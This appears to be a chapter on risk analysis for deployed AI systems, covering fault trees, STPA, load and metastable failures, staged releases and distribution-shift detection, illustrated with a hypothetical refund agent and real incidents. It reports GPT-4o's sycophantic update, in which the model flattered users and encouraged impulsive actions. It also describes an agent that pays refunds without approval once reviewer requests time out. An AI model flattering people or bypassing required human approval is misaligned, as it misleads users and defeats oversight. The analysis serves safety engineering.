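One way to find triggers is to start with a change in conditions and trace its effects. If a sale doubles the number of requests, the payment service may slow down, the agent may retry payments that have already gone through, and customers may receive two refunds.

Analysts can organize this kind of search with failure mode and effects analysis, listing how each part of a system could fail, along with the causes, warning signs and available controls. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI, with headings for data, models, tools, people, adversaries and governance. Its examples include tools that time out, outside software whose interface changes, and staff who don't know whom to alert. The last affects whether anyone notices and contains the technical failures.

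*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) turns the forward search into a test for the people who decide whether a system is safe enough. An expert prepares changes and keeps them secret until the test, such as halving the overseers' capacity, installing an unvalidated model update or adding a second instance. The decision-makers then predict how the hazards would shift and which safety claims would weaken.

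They also spend 90 minutes looking for overlooked objections using guidewords, a technique from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). For the refund agent's human approval step, the guideword "deferred" suggests that the reviewer might answer only after the agent has paid, and "assumed" suggests that the agent might treat an unanswered request as approved. Both would become more likely as the reviewers' queue grew.

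A forward search takes little effort, and an operator can repeat it before every planned change. Its main limitation is that people usually consider one change at a time, while the largest losses may occur only when several changes happen together.

### Working backward from a harm

A fault tree starts with the harm, called the top event, and works back to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an AND gate if all of them are necessary and with an OR gate if any one is enough. The smallest combinations of causes that would produce the top event are called *minimal cut sets*.

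For the refund agent, the top event could be a loss of more than $50,000 to duplicate refunds in one day. One minimal cut set has four parts: the agent retries unconfirmed payments, the payment service is slow, the finance team has raised the daily cap, and the staff who watch for odd patterns are too busy to notice them. Removing any one of the four blocks this route, but there may be other routes to the top event through an OR gate.

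*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why fault trees may be insufficient for AI. A neural network is hard to divide into parts whose failure rates can be combined, as engineers do with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. An AI system can also fail in a way that the tree doesn't include. Both objections mainly concern the model itself, but three of the four causes in the refund tree are ordinary facts about payments, finance and staffing, which a fault tree handles well.

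Published fault trees for working AI agents seem to be rare. The one in Touzet and colleagues is only an illustration and concerns AI-generated election disinformation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead works backward from recorded failures, examining the full records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where the error entered. A retailer could trace its own wrongful refunds in the same way, but this would cover only failures that have already happened.

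### Examining unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) concentrates on who or what controls each part of a system and what information they receive. The analyst defines the losses to avoid, maps the controllers and their feedback, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out why each might occur. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to machine-learning systems, checks whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or cut short. For the action "pay a refund", this could give:

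- **Absent:** the agent refuses a valid claim because the recall notice uses an unfamiliar product name.
- **Incorrect:** the agent pays a second time because confirmation of the first payment is late.
- **Out of sequence:** the agent pays before a reviewer has decided, because the approval request timed out.
- **Cut short:** the agent refunds one of three returned items and closes the case.

In the out-of-sequence case, the trigger is a long queue. The reviewers may be making correct decisions, the agent may be following its timeout rule, and the payment service may be working normally. An analyst who looks only for broken parts would miss this trigger. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

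Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails colleagues, revealing what the appointment is for. The researchers asked what the user and the other attendees value, turned those values into possible losses, and derived requirements, which they converted into exact rules for the tools. For example, an email must exclude information that is private from its recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email per attendee.

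They tested the rules in a formal model of the agent's tools and messages, using software that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is stronger evidence than a sample of test conversations, but it applies to a model with those tools and correctly labelled data. The team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a real agent. A similar rule for the refund agent would make the payment tool reject a second refund on an order until the first had succeeded or failed.

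STPA takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with 5 components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Many of these scenarios may not involve a trigger in ISO's sense. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German vehicle study, used STPA to look for triggering conditions and kept 55 of 103 scenarios. The others mostly involved faults in control units or communication networks.

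None of these studies compares the three methods on the same AI system. For a small operator, it seems reasonable to search forward before each planned change, build fault trees for the one or two worst harms, and use STPA only where decisions pass between people and software.

### How a list of triggers goes wrong

Treating connected triggers as separate can give a badly wrong answer, even when the list contains every relevant trigger. In the fault tree for duplicate refunds, suppose three conditions each hold on 2% of days: the payment service is slow, the cap is higher than usual, and the staff are too busy. If these were independent, all three would coincide on a given day with probability 0.02³, or about once in 340 years. But if sales cause all three, and sales take up 2% of days, they coincide on about seven days a year. The list should have a single entry for the first day of a sale,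 with the three effects under it.

A trigger can also coincide with greater exposure. For example, a sale slows the payment service just when the retailer has the most orders to refund. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for the dependence between meeting a trigger and being in a scenario where it can cause harm.

Another mistake is to assume that triggers nobody has found do not exist. Suppose the retailer tests the agent on 1,000 randomly chosen, realistic conversations and finds no new type of failure. If such failures occurred in 0.3% of conversations, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. But at 100,000 conversations a day, even a rate of 0.2% would mean 200 failures daily. The retailer also learns little from the test about failures during a sale or a recall if neither was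 under way when it collected the conversations. A list of triggers should therefore include an entry for unidentified ones, and the operator should keep looking for them after release. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set up field monitoring before release, partly because new triggers may appear and old assumptions may stop being true.

Safeguards can fail because of the same trigger that makes them necessary. ISO describes a driver-assistance system that steers wrongly under one triggering condition, while a second condition prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver is inattentive. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. An analyst who assumed the camera always worked would leave this scenario off the list.

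A safeguard can be part of the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a scan of Who&When, a public collection of failed agent runs. In 45% of the hand-crafted cases, the run ended in a content-filter crash on the model provider's side, and the surrounding software then gave a final answer that no agent had produced. That figure covers one research collection and doesn't measure how often deployed agents fail this way. The robotaxis' requests for human confirmation in San Francisco were also a safety measure that became part of the failure.

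*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a requirement that safeguards always match the capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. If the safeguards fall behind, the operator's system must detect the mismatch and strengthen them or restrict what the model can do. A similar rule could apply to load. The retailer would record how many approval requests its staff can handle in an hour, and lower the number of refunds the agent may issue once the queue exceeded that number. Without such a rule, the retailer should rate the first day of the sale as though human review were slow or absent.

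## Assessing new load and changes to the system

*New load* is a rise in the demand on an AI system or its supervisors. For example, a retailer's sale can slow human review and overload the model's servers and the payment service. Before the sale, the retailer can estimate how slow review will become on the first day from how many cases it expects and how quickly staff can decide them. There are at least four kinds of new load, and a system can have ample capacity for one kind but none for another. The measurements below are suggestions, not an industry standard.

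| Kind of load | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Request volume | Requests in the busiest minute, as a share of tested capacity | Waiting times rise faster than requests |
| Running copies | Copies running at once, and how many use each shared database, tool or account | Shared components time out more often, although each copy does the same work as before |
| Task length | Steps between one check of the work and the next | Staff correct a growing share of finished tasks |
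| Human review | Cases arriving per hour against cases staff can decide properly, and the age of the oldest waiting case | The oldest case keeps getting older, or staff suddenly approve cases much faster |

### Why load acts non-linearly

In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random and a single server handles them one at a time. If the server can handle μ requests a second and λ arrive, the mean time a request spends in the system, including its wait, is 1/(μ − λ). For a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second:

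| Requests per second | Mean time in the system |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 | 0.05 seconds |
| 90 | 0.10 seconds |
| 95 | 0.20 seconds |
| 99 | 1.00 second |

The time is five times longer at 90% use than at 50%, and ten times longer again at 99%. At 100% there is no stable average, and above that the queue grows for as long as the surge lasts. If demand rises by a quarter, requests take a third longer on a server that was at 50% use, while a server that was at 80% reaches its limit. Real services have many servers and more complex arrival patterns, so their numbers differ, but waiting times still rise steeply near capacity. A daily average can hide this completely, which is why the table uses the busiest minute.

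Extra copies add load to whatever they share. If each copy's work also grows with the number of copies, the total load grows roughly with the square of that number. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes an outage on December 11, 2024 with this pattern, though the copies were machines and not AI agents. Engineers installed a monitoring service on every machine in hundreds of clusters, and it made each machine run operations that took more work in larger clusters. The largest clusters overwhelmed their control systems. If the work per machine is proportional to cluster size, a cluster with ten times as many machines generates a hundred times the load. AI agents could create the same pattern if each one read every other agent's messages. If each agent sent one message per round, ten agents would read 90 messages per round, and a hundred would read 9,900.

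Task length matters because small error rates accumulate over steps just as they do over copies. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, at least one error occurs in about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Ten 100-step tasks together average one error, as does one 1,000-step task, but the long task is worse because an early mistake can spoil hundreds of later steps before anyone looks. If a check after each step caught and repaired 90% of errors, the chance of an unrepaired error in the 1,000-step task would fall to about 10%. The independence assumption is doubtful, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably keep making related mistakes.

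Human reviewers' workload is the number of requests multiplied by the share that the system refers to them. If a sale doubles the requests and unfamiliar products double the share, the workload quadruples.

Suppose the refund agent's reviewers can decide 200 cases an hour and normally receive 150, and the agent treats a request as approved if nobody answers within 30 minutes. The sale brings 260 cases an hour for three hours, so the queue grows by 60 an hour. After an hour and 40 minutes it holds 100 cases, which is 30 minutes' work. From then on, new requests time out and the agent pays without approval, even though the reviewers are still deciding 200 cases an hour. If the timed-out cases stay in the queue, this continues until about an hour and a half after the surge ends.

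Tired reviewers can clear a queue by approving cases without reading them, so a short queue is reassuring only if they still spend as much time on each case as before.

### Overload that outlasts its trigger

The reviewers' queue empties once the sale slows. Some overloads persist after their trigger has passed. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) call this *metastable failure* in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*.

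Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80. A fault briefly slows it, and because replies arrive late, the customers' software sends every request twice, which raises demand to 160 a second. When the fault clears, the service can handle 100 requests a second again, but it still receives 160. Replies therefore stay late, the resending continues, and an engineer who looks for the original fault will find nothing wrong.

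According to *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), this cannot happen if normal load stays below normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the overload. With a single resend the factor is 2, so the service in the example is safe below 50 requests a second. With up to two resends the limit is about 33, and with unlimited resends no load is safe. A service above the limit can still recover if the trigger is short. At 80 requests a second, engineers have to act before resending raises demand by 25%, which would bring it to the service's capacity of 100.

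Operators run above the safe limit because it is much cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores common answers, handles 90% of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

The same study searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, counting one case from inside Twitter. They included at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Resending sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors and hidden bugs triggered about 45% and load spikes about 35%, and many failures had more than one trigger. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted three days. Companies mostly publish reports on their worst incidents, and some reports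 were too vague to classify with confidence, so these figures describe severe failures and don't show how often metastable failures occur.

AWS had another in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that a fault in the system that directs traffic to a database made the database unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Engineers repaired the fault by 2:25 a.m. By then a second system had lost track of the physical servers it managed, and it began to register them again. There were so many servers that registrations expired before the system could finish them, which added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting machines to clear their queues. The system had registered every server by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original repair, and backlogs elsewhere took longer to clear.

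Later research tries to find such weaknesses before they cause an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that can handle 10 requests a second. The load was 5 requests a second for five minutes, 15 for ten minutes, and then 5 again for half an hour. Clients gave up on a reply after five seconds and retried up to five times. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests but never recovered when it had room for 150, so the longer queue did not add a safety margin in this case. This is probably because a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, by which time the clients have given up on every request in it, while a queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds.

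The standard explanation, overload, may also be too narrow. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace these failures to components whose attempts to recover disturb one another. In their simulation, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30, and clients resend every unanswered request after four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but a larger one leaves a backlog that keeps growing after the surge ends, because the server spends its time answering duplicates. Making clients wait longer before each new attempt fixes this, and so does serving original requests before repeats, without the extra delay. In a case from a gaming company, the number of active servers kept rising and falling instead. An operator who watched only waiting times could miss this.

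This evidence comes mostly from conventional cloud software, though Isaacs and colleagues include an OpenAI outage among recent examples. AI agents could add more load than a client that repeats a single request. For example, an agent that times out at step 90 of a 100-step task and starts over almost doubles the work for that task.

### Remote assistants in the San Francisco blackout

The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco led to a well-documented case of overloaded human review. Waymo suspended its robotaxi service at about 5:55 p.m., and normal service resumed the next day, by evening according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

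At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). One operator for 43 cars can be enough if requests are scattered. As an illustration, if all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once and each answer took a minute, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes, even with all 70 operators on duty and no requests from other cities. The number on duty that evening is unknown, and SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to cars among the details that Waymo declined to disclose.

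The same surge also overloaded the hotline that firefighters and dispatchers call when they need a Waymo moved, so an analyst would have been wrong to treat it as an independent backup for remote assistance. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times during the blackout and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Starting in July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, limits the wait for a human operator to 30 seconds. Waymo counted 62 stalled cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and first responders moved two themselves.

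It is unclear whether this was a metastable failure, because the blackout was still going on when Waymo stopped the service. Stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis, which could then need help too, so one ingredient of a metastable failure was present.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars crossed 7,000 dark traffic signals, which supports his view. But the rule that made cars request confirmation was also a design choice, and it determined how much work reached the operators.

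Waymo has since updated its cars to ask for less help in a blackout. The company also said at the hearing that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but its representative could not say how many people it had added. Another representative said that Waymo can increase remote assistance to match demand. This helps only if extra staff start work faster than the queue grows, and in December less than an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension. Outsiders can therefore conclude that each car probably asks for less help than before, but they cannot calculate the spare capacity for the next blackout.

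### A routine load-balancing change at Anthropic

Load played a different role in Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025. The load-balancing change altered where requests went but not how many arrived, and Anthropic states that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand or server load.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 5 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 start going to the wrong servers, about 0.8% at first |
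| August 25–26 | Two more faults arrive with other changes; one makes models insert stray Thai or Chinese characters |
| August 29 | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| September 2 | Engineers reverse the change behind the stray characters |
| September 4 | Engineers deploy a fix for the routing |
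| September 16–18 | The routing fix finishes reaching Anthropic's own service, Google's cloud and then Amazon's |

The share of misrouted requests rose twentyfold without any change to the model, so an operator who re-rates the hazard only when a new model arrives would have missed the increase. The rate also varied widely by platform. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a single rating for Sonnet 4 would have been wrong on most platforms.

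The share of requests also understates how many people the fault reached. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same kind of server as the first. So some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the mix of complaints did not point to a single cause.

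Three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the problems. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which should reveal a change like the one on August 29 sooner than pre-release tests can.

### Updates to models, prompts and tools

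Unlike added load, an update replaces part of the system, so earlier test results may no longer apply. For the refund agent, a new model might apply the returns policy more generously. Adding a line about keeping customers happy to the prompt (the model's standing instructions) might have the same effect. If a new version of the payment tool waited five seconds for confirmation instead of 30, the agent would retry more payments even with the same model and prompt.

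OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful case because the company published the warnings it had and its reasons for going ahead. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

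The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

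The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. People often rate a flattering model highly, so their approval could not distinguish a better model from a more sycophantic one. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which it thinks probably contributed to the problem. The training and the test therefore relied on similar evidence, and the only independent evidence OpenAI had was the testers' vague impression.

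OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the problem by weakening the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Testing each change separately doesn't rule out such a combined effect, and five changes can combine in ten different pairs, plus larger groups.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The speed of the prompt fix is also a reason to treat prompt edits as updates, since a few badly chosen lines can presumably worsen the behaviour of every copy just as quickly.

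### What a staged release can detect

A staged release gives a change to a small part of a deployment first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad change and tests the change on real users. OpenAI's A/B test and Anthropic's small "canary" groups are versions of it, but both companies still missed serious faults.

One reason is the number of cases. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's conversations normally end in a wrongful refund and an update raises this to 1.5%. In a stage of 500 conversations, the expected number of wrongful refunds rises from 5 to 7.5, which is well within ordinary variation. In a stage of 10,000, it rises from 100 to 150, an increase of about five standard deviations, so the retailer would almost certainly notice if it checked every refund. If it measured only customer satisfaction, it would miss the increase at any stage size.

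Each stage of a release also has to last longer than the delay between a change and its first visible effect. In OpenAI's outage of December 2024, the monitoring service spread to all clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Each machine temporarily stored the addresses it needed to reach other services, so the failures stayed hidden until those addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m., when most of the release window had passed. No practical stage would have been long enough for Anthropic's routing fault, which stayed small for more than three weeks until another change enlarged it.

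Small stages are especially likely to miss faults that depend on load. OpenAI had tried the monitoring service on a staging cluster the day before and seen no problem, because only clusters above a certain size were vulnerable. Likewise, if 10 of the retailer's 1,000 agents receive an update that doubles their calls to the payment service, total calls rise by just 1%, but they will have doubled once all 1,000 agents have the update.

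### A procedure before a surge or an update

An operator can combine these lessons into five steps. The figures continue the refund example and are illustrations.

1. **Measure spare capacity.** The retailer finds the highest load that each part can handle without slowing, including the reviewers. Suppose the payment service can process 100 payments a minute and the agent may retry each payment once. The safe limit is then 50 a minute. A normal peak of 40 is below it, but the sale's expected peak of 80 is not, so a brief slowdown that would ordinarily pass could persist during the sale.

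2. **Replay the expected surge.** The retailer takes requests from an earlier sale, scales them up and sends them to a test copy of the system with payments disabled. It keeps measuring after the load has returned to normal, since a metastable failure shows itself only then. Isaacs and colleagues start with a mathematical model that takes seconds, then use a simulation and an emulator to choose the few settings worth a stress test on the real service. They regard only the last as convincing to the people who run a service. Live tests carry a danger of their own, because the Twitter failure in Huang and colleagues' study began with a peak-load test on a busy day.

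3. **Test safeguards under the surge.** Staff review cases at the expected rate, with some deliberately wrong refunds among them, and the retailer counts how many they catch. It also checks that the daily cap still stops payments and that engineers can switch off the agent while everything is slow. OpenAI's engineers identified the cause of the December 2024 outage within minutes, but the overload locked them out of the controls they needed to remove it. Full recovery took more than four hours.

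4. **Release in stages.** The retailer makes one change at a time, so that it can connect a jump in complaints with its cause, and makes none on the first day of the sale. It decides beforehand how many cases each stage needs, how long it must last and what would stop it. Testers' unexplained unease should be enough to delay the next stage. For faults that depend on load, the retailer repeats the replay with every copy updated.

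5. **Record what would raise the rating.** Whoever is on duty can then raise it without having to reconstruct the analysis in the middle of a surge:

| Observation | Why it would raise the rating |
|---|---|
| Payments exceed 50 a minute | A brief slowdown could become self-sustaining |
| Retries exceed 5% of payment calls | The feedback may already have started |
| The oldest approval request is 15 minutes old | At 30 minutes the agent pays without approval |
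| Reviewers' average time per case falls by half | Staff may be approving cases without reading them |
| Someone has changed the model, prompt, a tool or the routing in the past week | Earlier test results may no longer apply |
| The replay did not recover after the load fell | A real surge could cause an outage that needs manual repair |

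## Assessing distribution shift

The inputs to an AI system can change even when its load is steady and nobody has updated anything. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs or relationships that developers built and tested a system on and those it encounters in use. Updates are usually logged with a date, but a shift may show up only as a rise in mistakes, which nobody can measure until the correct answers are known, sometimes months later. A large shift is fairly easy to detect with enough data, but a hazard rating needs an estimate of how many more failures the shift will cause, which is much harder to produce.

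### Covariate, label and concept shift

Consider a hypothetical model that reads chest X-rays and patient records and flags people who may have bacterial pneumonia. Write *x* for its inputs and *y* for the true diagnosis. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define the kinds of shift by what changes and what stays fixed:

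- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs p(x) changes, but the chance of pneumonia for a given input, p(y|x), does not. For example, the hospital starts to admit older patients. An 80-year-old with a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia as before, but the model sees more 80-year-olds.
- In *label shift*, the share of patients with the disease, p(y), changes, but the disease produces the same signs, p(x|y). An outbreak might raise the share from 5% to 20%.
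- In *concept shift*, which Dolin and colleagues call concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes. COVID-19 arrives, and X-rays that used to indicate bacterial pneumonia now often come from patients with a virus. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* uses the same pair of diseases as its example.

Label shift matters in the outbreak even though the disease looks the same. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with bacterial pneumonia and 10% of those without it. At 5% prevalence, it correctly flags 4% of all patients and wrongly flags 9.5%, so about 30% of flagged patients have the disease. At 20% prevalence, the figures are 16% and 8%, so about 67% of flagged patients have it. A doctor who still reads a flag as a 30% chance will underestimate how likely the disease is. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) describes the same underestimation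 in classifiers trained before an epidemic.

Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift. COVID-19 changed both who came to hospital and what their symptoms meant. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the requirement that p(y|x) stay fixed under covariate shift, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and the outcome. The strict definitions are still useful for estimating failures, because each estimate relies on something having stayed the same.

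### Detecting a shift

**The population stability index (PSI)** compares the shares of inputs that fall into fixed groups. Banks use it to check credit scorecards, because they may have to wait 12 months to learn which customers default. If group *j* had share *q*ⱼ when developers built the model and has share *P*ⱼ now:

PSI = Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*P*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

In testing, 50% of the hypothetical refund agent's conversations concerned late deliveries, 30% wrong items and 20% damaged items. The shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. Late deliveries contribute (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.10 to the index, wrong items contribute nothing, and damaged items contribute (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.14. The total is about 0.24.

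*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common rule of thumb in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change. By this rule, the doubling of damaged-item claims is a small change.

The rule doesn't account for sample size or the number of groups. If nothing has changed and the retailer samples only 50 conversations, chance will push the index above 0.1 about 8% of the time with these three groups, and most of the time with ten equal groups. With 1,000 conversations, this will almost never happen. An empty group is a worse problem because it makes the index infinite. If the retailer groups messages by language, a single message in a new language will cause this.

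The PSI normally covers one attribute at a time, so it can miss a change in combinations. For example, the share of each language and each claim type could stay the same while damaged-item claims moved from English speakers to Spanish speakers. The PSI also cannot distinguish a change in people from a change in how they are measured. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then checks everyone's credit for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every record even though nobody has become a worse borrower.

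**A domain classifier** is a second model that learns to tell old inputs from new ones. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) train it on half of the old and new data and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. On 1,000 test inputs, half old and half new, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so 55% accuracy would be strong evidence of a shift.

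This method needs no predefined groups and can detect changed combinations. It can also list the inputs it most confidently classes as new for staff to read. But it needs a lot of data, and it may pick up a difference that doesn't matter. If every recent message carries a new app version number, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy even if what customers want hasn't changed.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares how similar inputs are within each set with how similar they are across the two:

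MMD² = (mean similarity of two old inputs) + (mean similarity of two new inputs) − 2 × (mean similarity of an old and a new input)

The similarity function, called a kernel, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they become more different. To measure the shift, the analyst adds the mean similarity among old inputs to the mean similarity among new inputs, then subtracts twice the mean similarity between old and new inputs. If these three means are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. Without a shift, it should be close to 0. To check whether chance could explain a result, the analyst repeatedly shuffles which inputs count as old and new and recalculates.

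MMD also needs no groups, but someone has to turn each input into numbers and choose a suitable kernel. The number of similarity calculations grows with the square of the sample size. Comparing 1,000 old inputs with 1,000 new ones takes about 2 million, and ten times the data takes a hundred times as many. MMD gives only a single distance, which doesn't show which inputs changed.

Rabanser and colleagues tested these two methods and several others on simulated shifts in two collections of small images. This is the share of shifts that each approach detected:

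| New images available | Domain classifier | MMD on compressed images | Separate tests on the original model's output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 43% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 61% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | Not run | 79% |

An operator whose model chooses among fixed answers already has the probabilities in the last column, because the model produces them. But small shifts were hard to detect, even with the best method. When the researchers removed some images of one class, it detected the change only 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

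The length of the period an operator compares also affects whether a shift is detected. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) applied MMD to the outputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one block, but moving 14-day windows revealed shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window dilutes a brief change, while a short one contains fewer cases, so it makes sense to run both.

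All of these methods can miss concept shift, because they don't use the correct answers. A model trained on data from COVID-19 patients before vaccination would dangerously overestimate deaths afterwards, according to *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases*. If the records didn't include vaccination, the inputs could look much the same as before.

### Why the same shift can raise or lower the hazard

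The refund agent's PSI of 0.24 depends only on the shares of conversations. Its effect on failures depends on where the agent makes mistakes. The table gives error rates for two hypothetical versions of the agent:

| Conversation | Old share | New share | Error rate, version A | Error rate, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 50% | 30% | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong item | 30% | 30% | 2% | 2% |
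| Damaged item | 20% | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| **Total error before the shift** | | | **3.1%** | **5.8%** |
| **Total error after the shift** | | | **4.9%** | **4.0%** |

Version A's total error has risen from 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.1% to 0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.9%. Version B makes most of its mistakes on late deliveries, which have become rarer, so its error has fallen. An alarm set at a PSI of 0.2 would go off for both versions.

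A detectable shift can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though the two sets are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. When the researchers checked whether the shift was harmful, they found no cause for concern.

Very large samples make this problem worse. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 bank customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard significance test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would rebuild a scorecard over so small a difference. A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if nothing had changed, so it cannot measure hazard.

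### From a shift to expected failures

Calculating the new error rate from unlabelled inputs requires an assumption. *Causality matters in medical imaging* notes that if the new data can differ from the old in any way, performance on the new data can be arbitrarily poor. The methods below rely on different assumptions, so an operator should choose one whose assumption is believable.

**Reweighting** suits covariate shift. The operator weights each old case with a known answer by the new share of such inputs divided by the old share. For the refund agent, the weights are 0.6 for late deliveries, 1 for wrong items and 2 for damaged items, which reproduces the 4.9% for version A. The estimate is valid if the error rate within each group has not changed and the old data include every type of new input. The estimate can also rest on very little evidence. If damaged items had been only 1% of 1,000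 test conversations and were now 40%, those ten conversations would carry 40% of the weight.

Label shift needs a different calculation, which *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) develops for any classifier. The pneumonia model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others. If it starts to flag 24% of all patients, the new prevalence π satisfies 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24, which gives π = 20%. Missed cases, the more dangerous kind of error, have then risen from 1% of all patients to 4%, while false alarms have fallen from 9.5% to 8%, so the total error has risen only from 10.5% to 12%.

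That calculation holds only if pneumonia still looks the same. If the additional flags came from COVID-19 patients, the formula would still return 20%, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the calculation alone.

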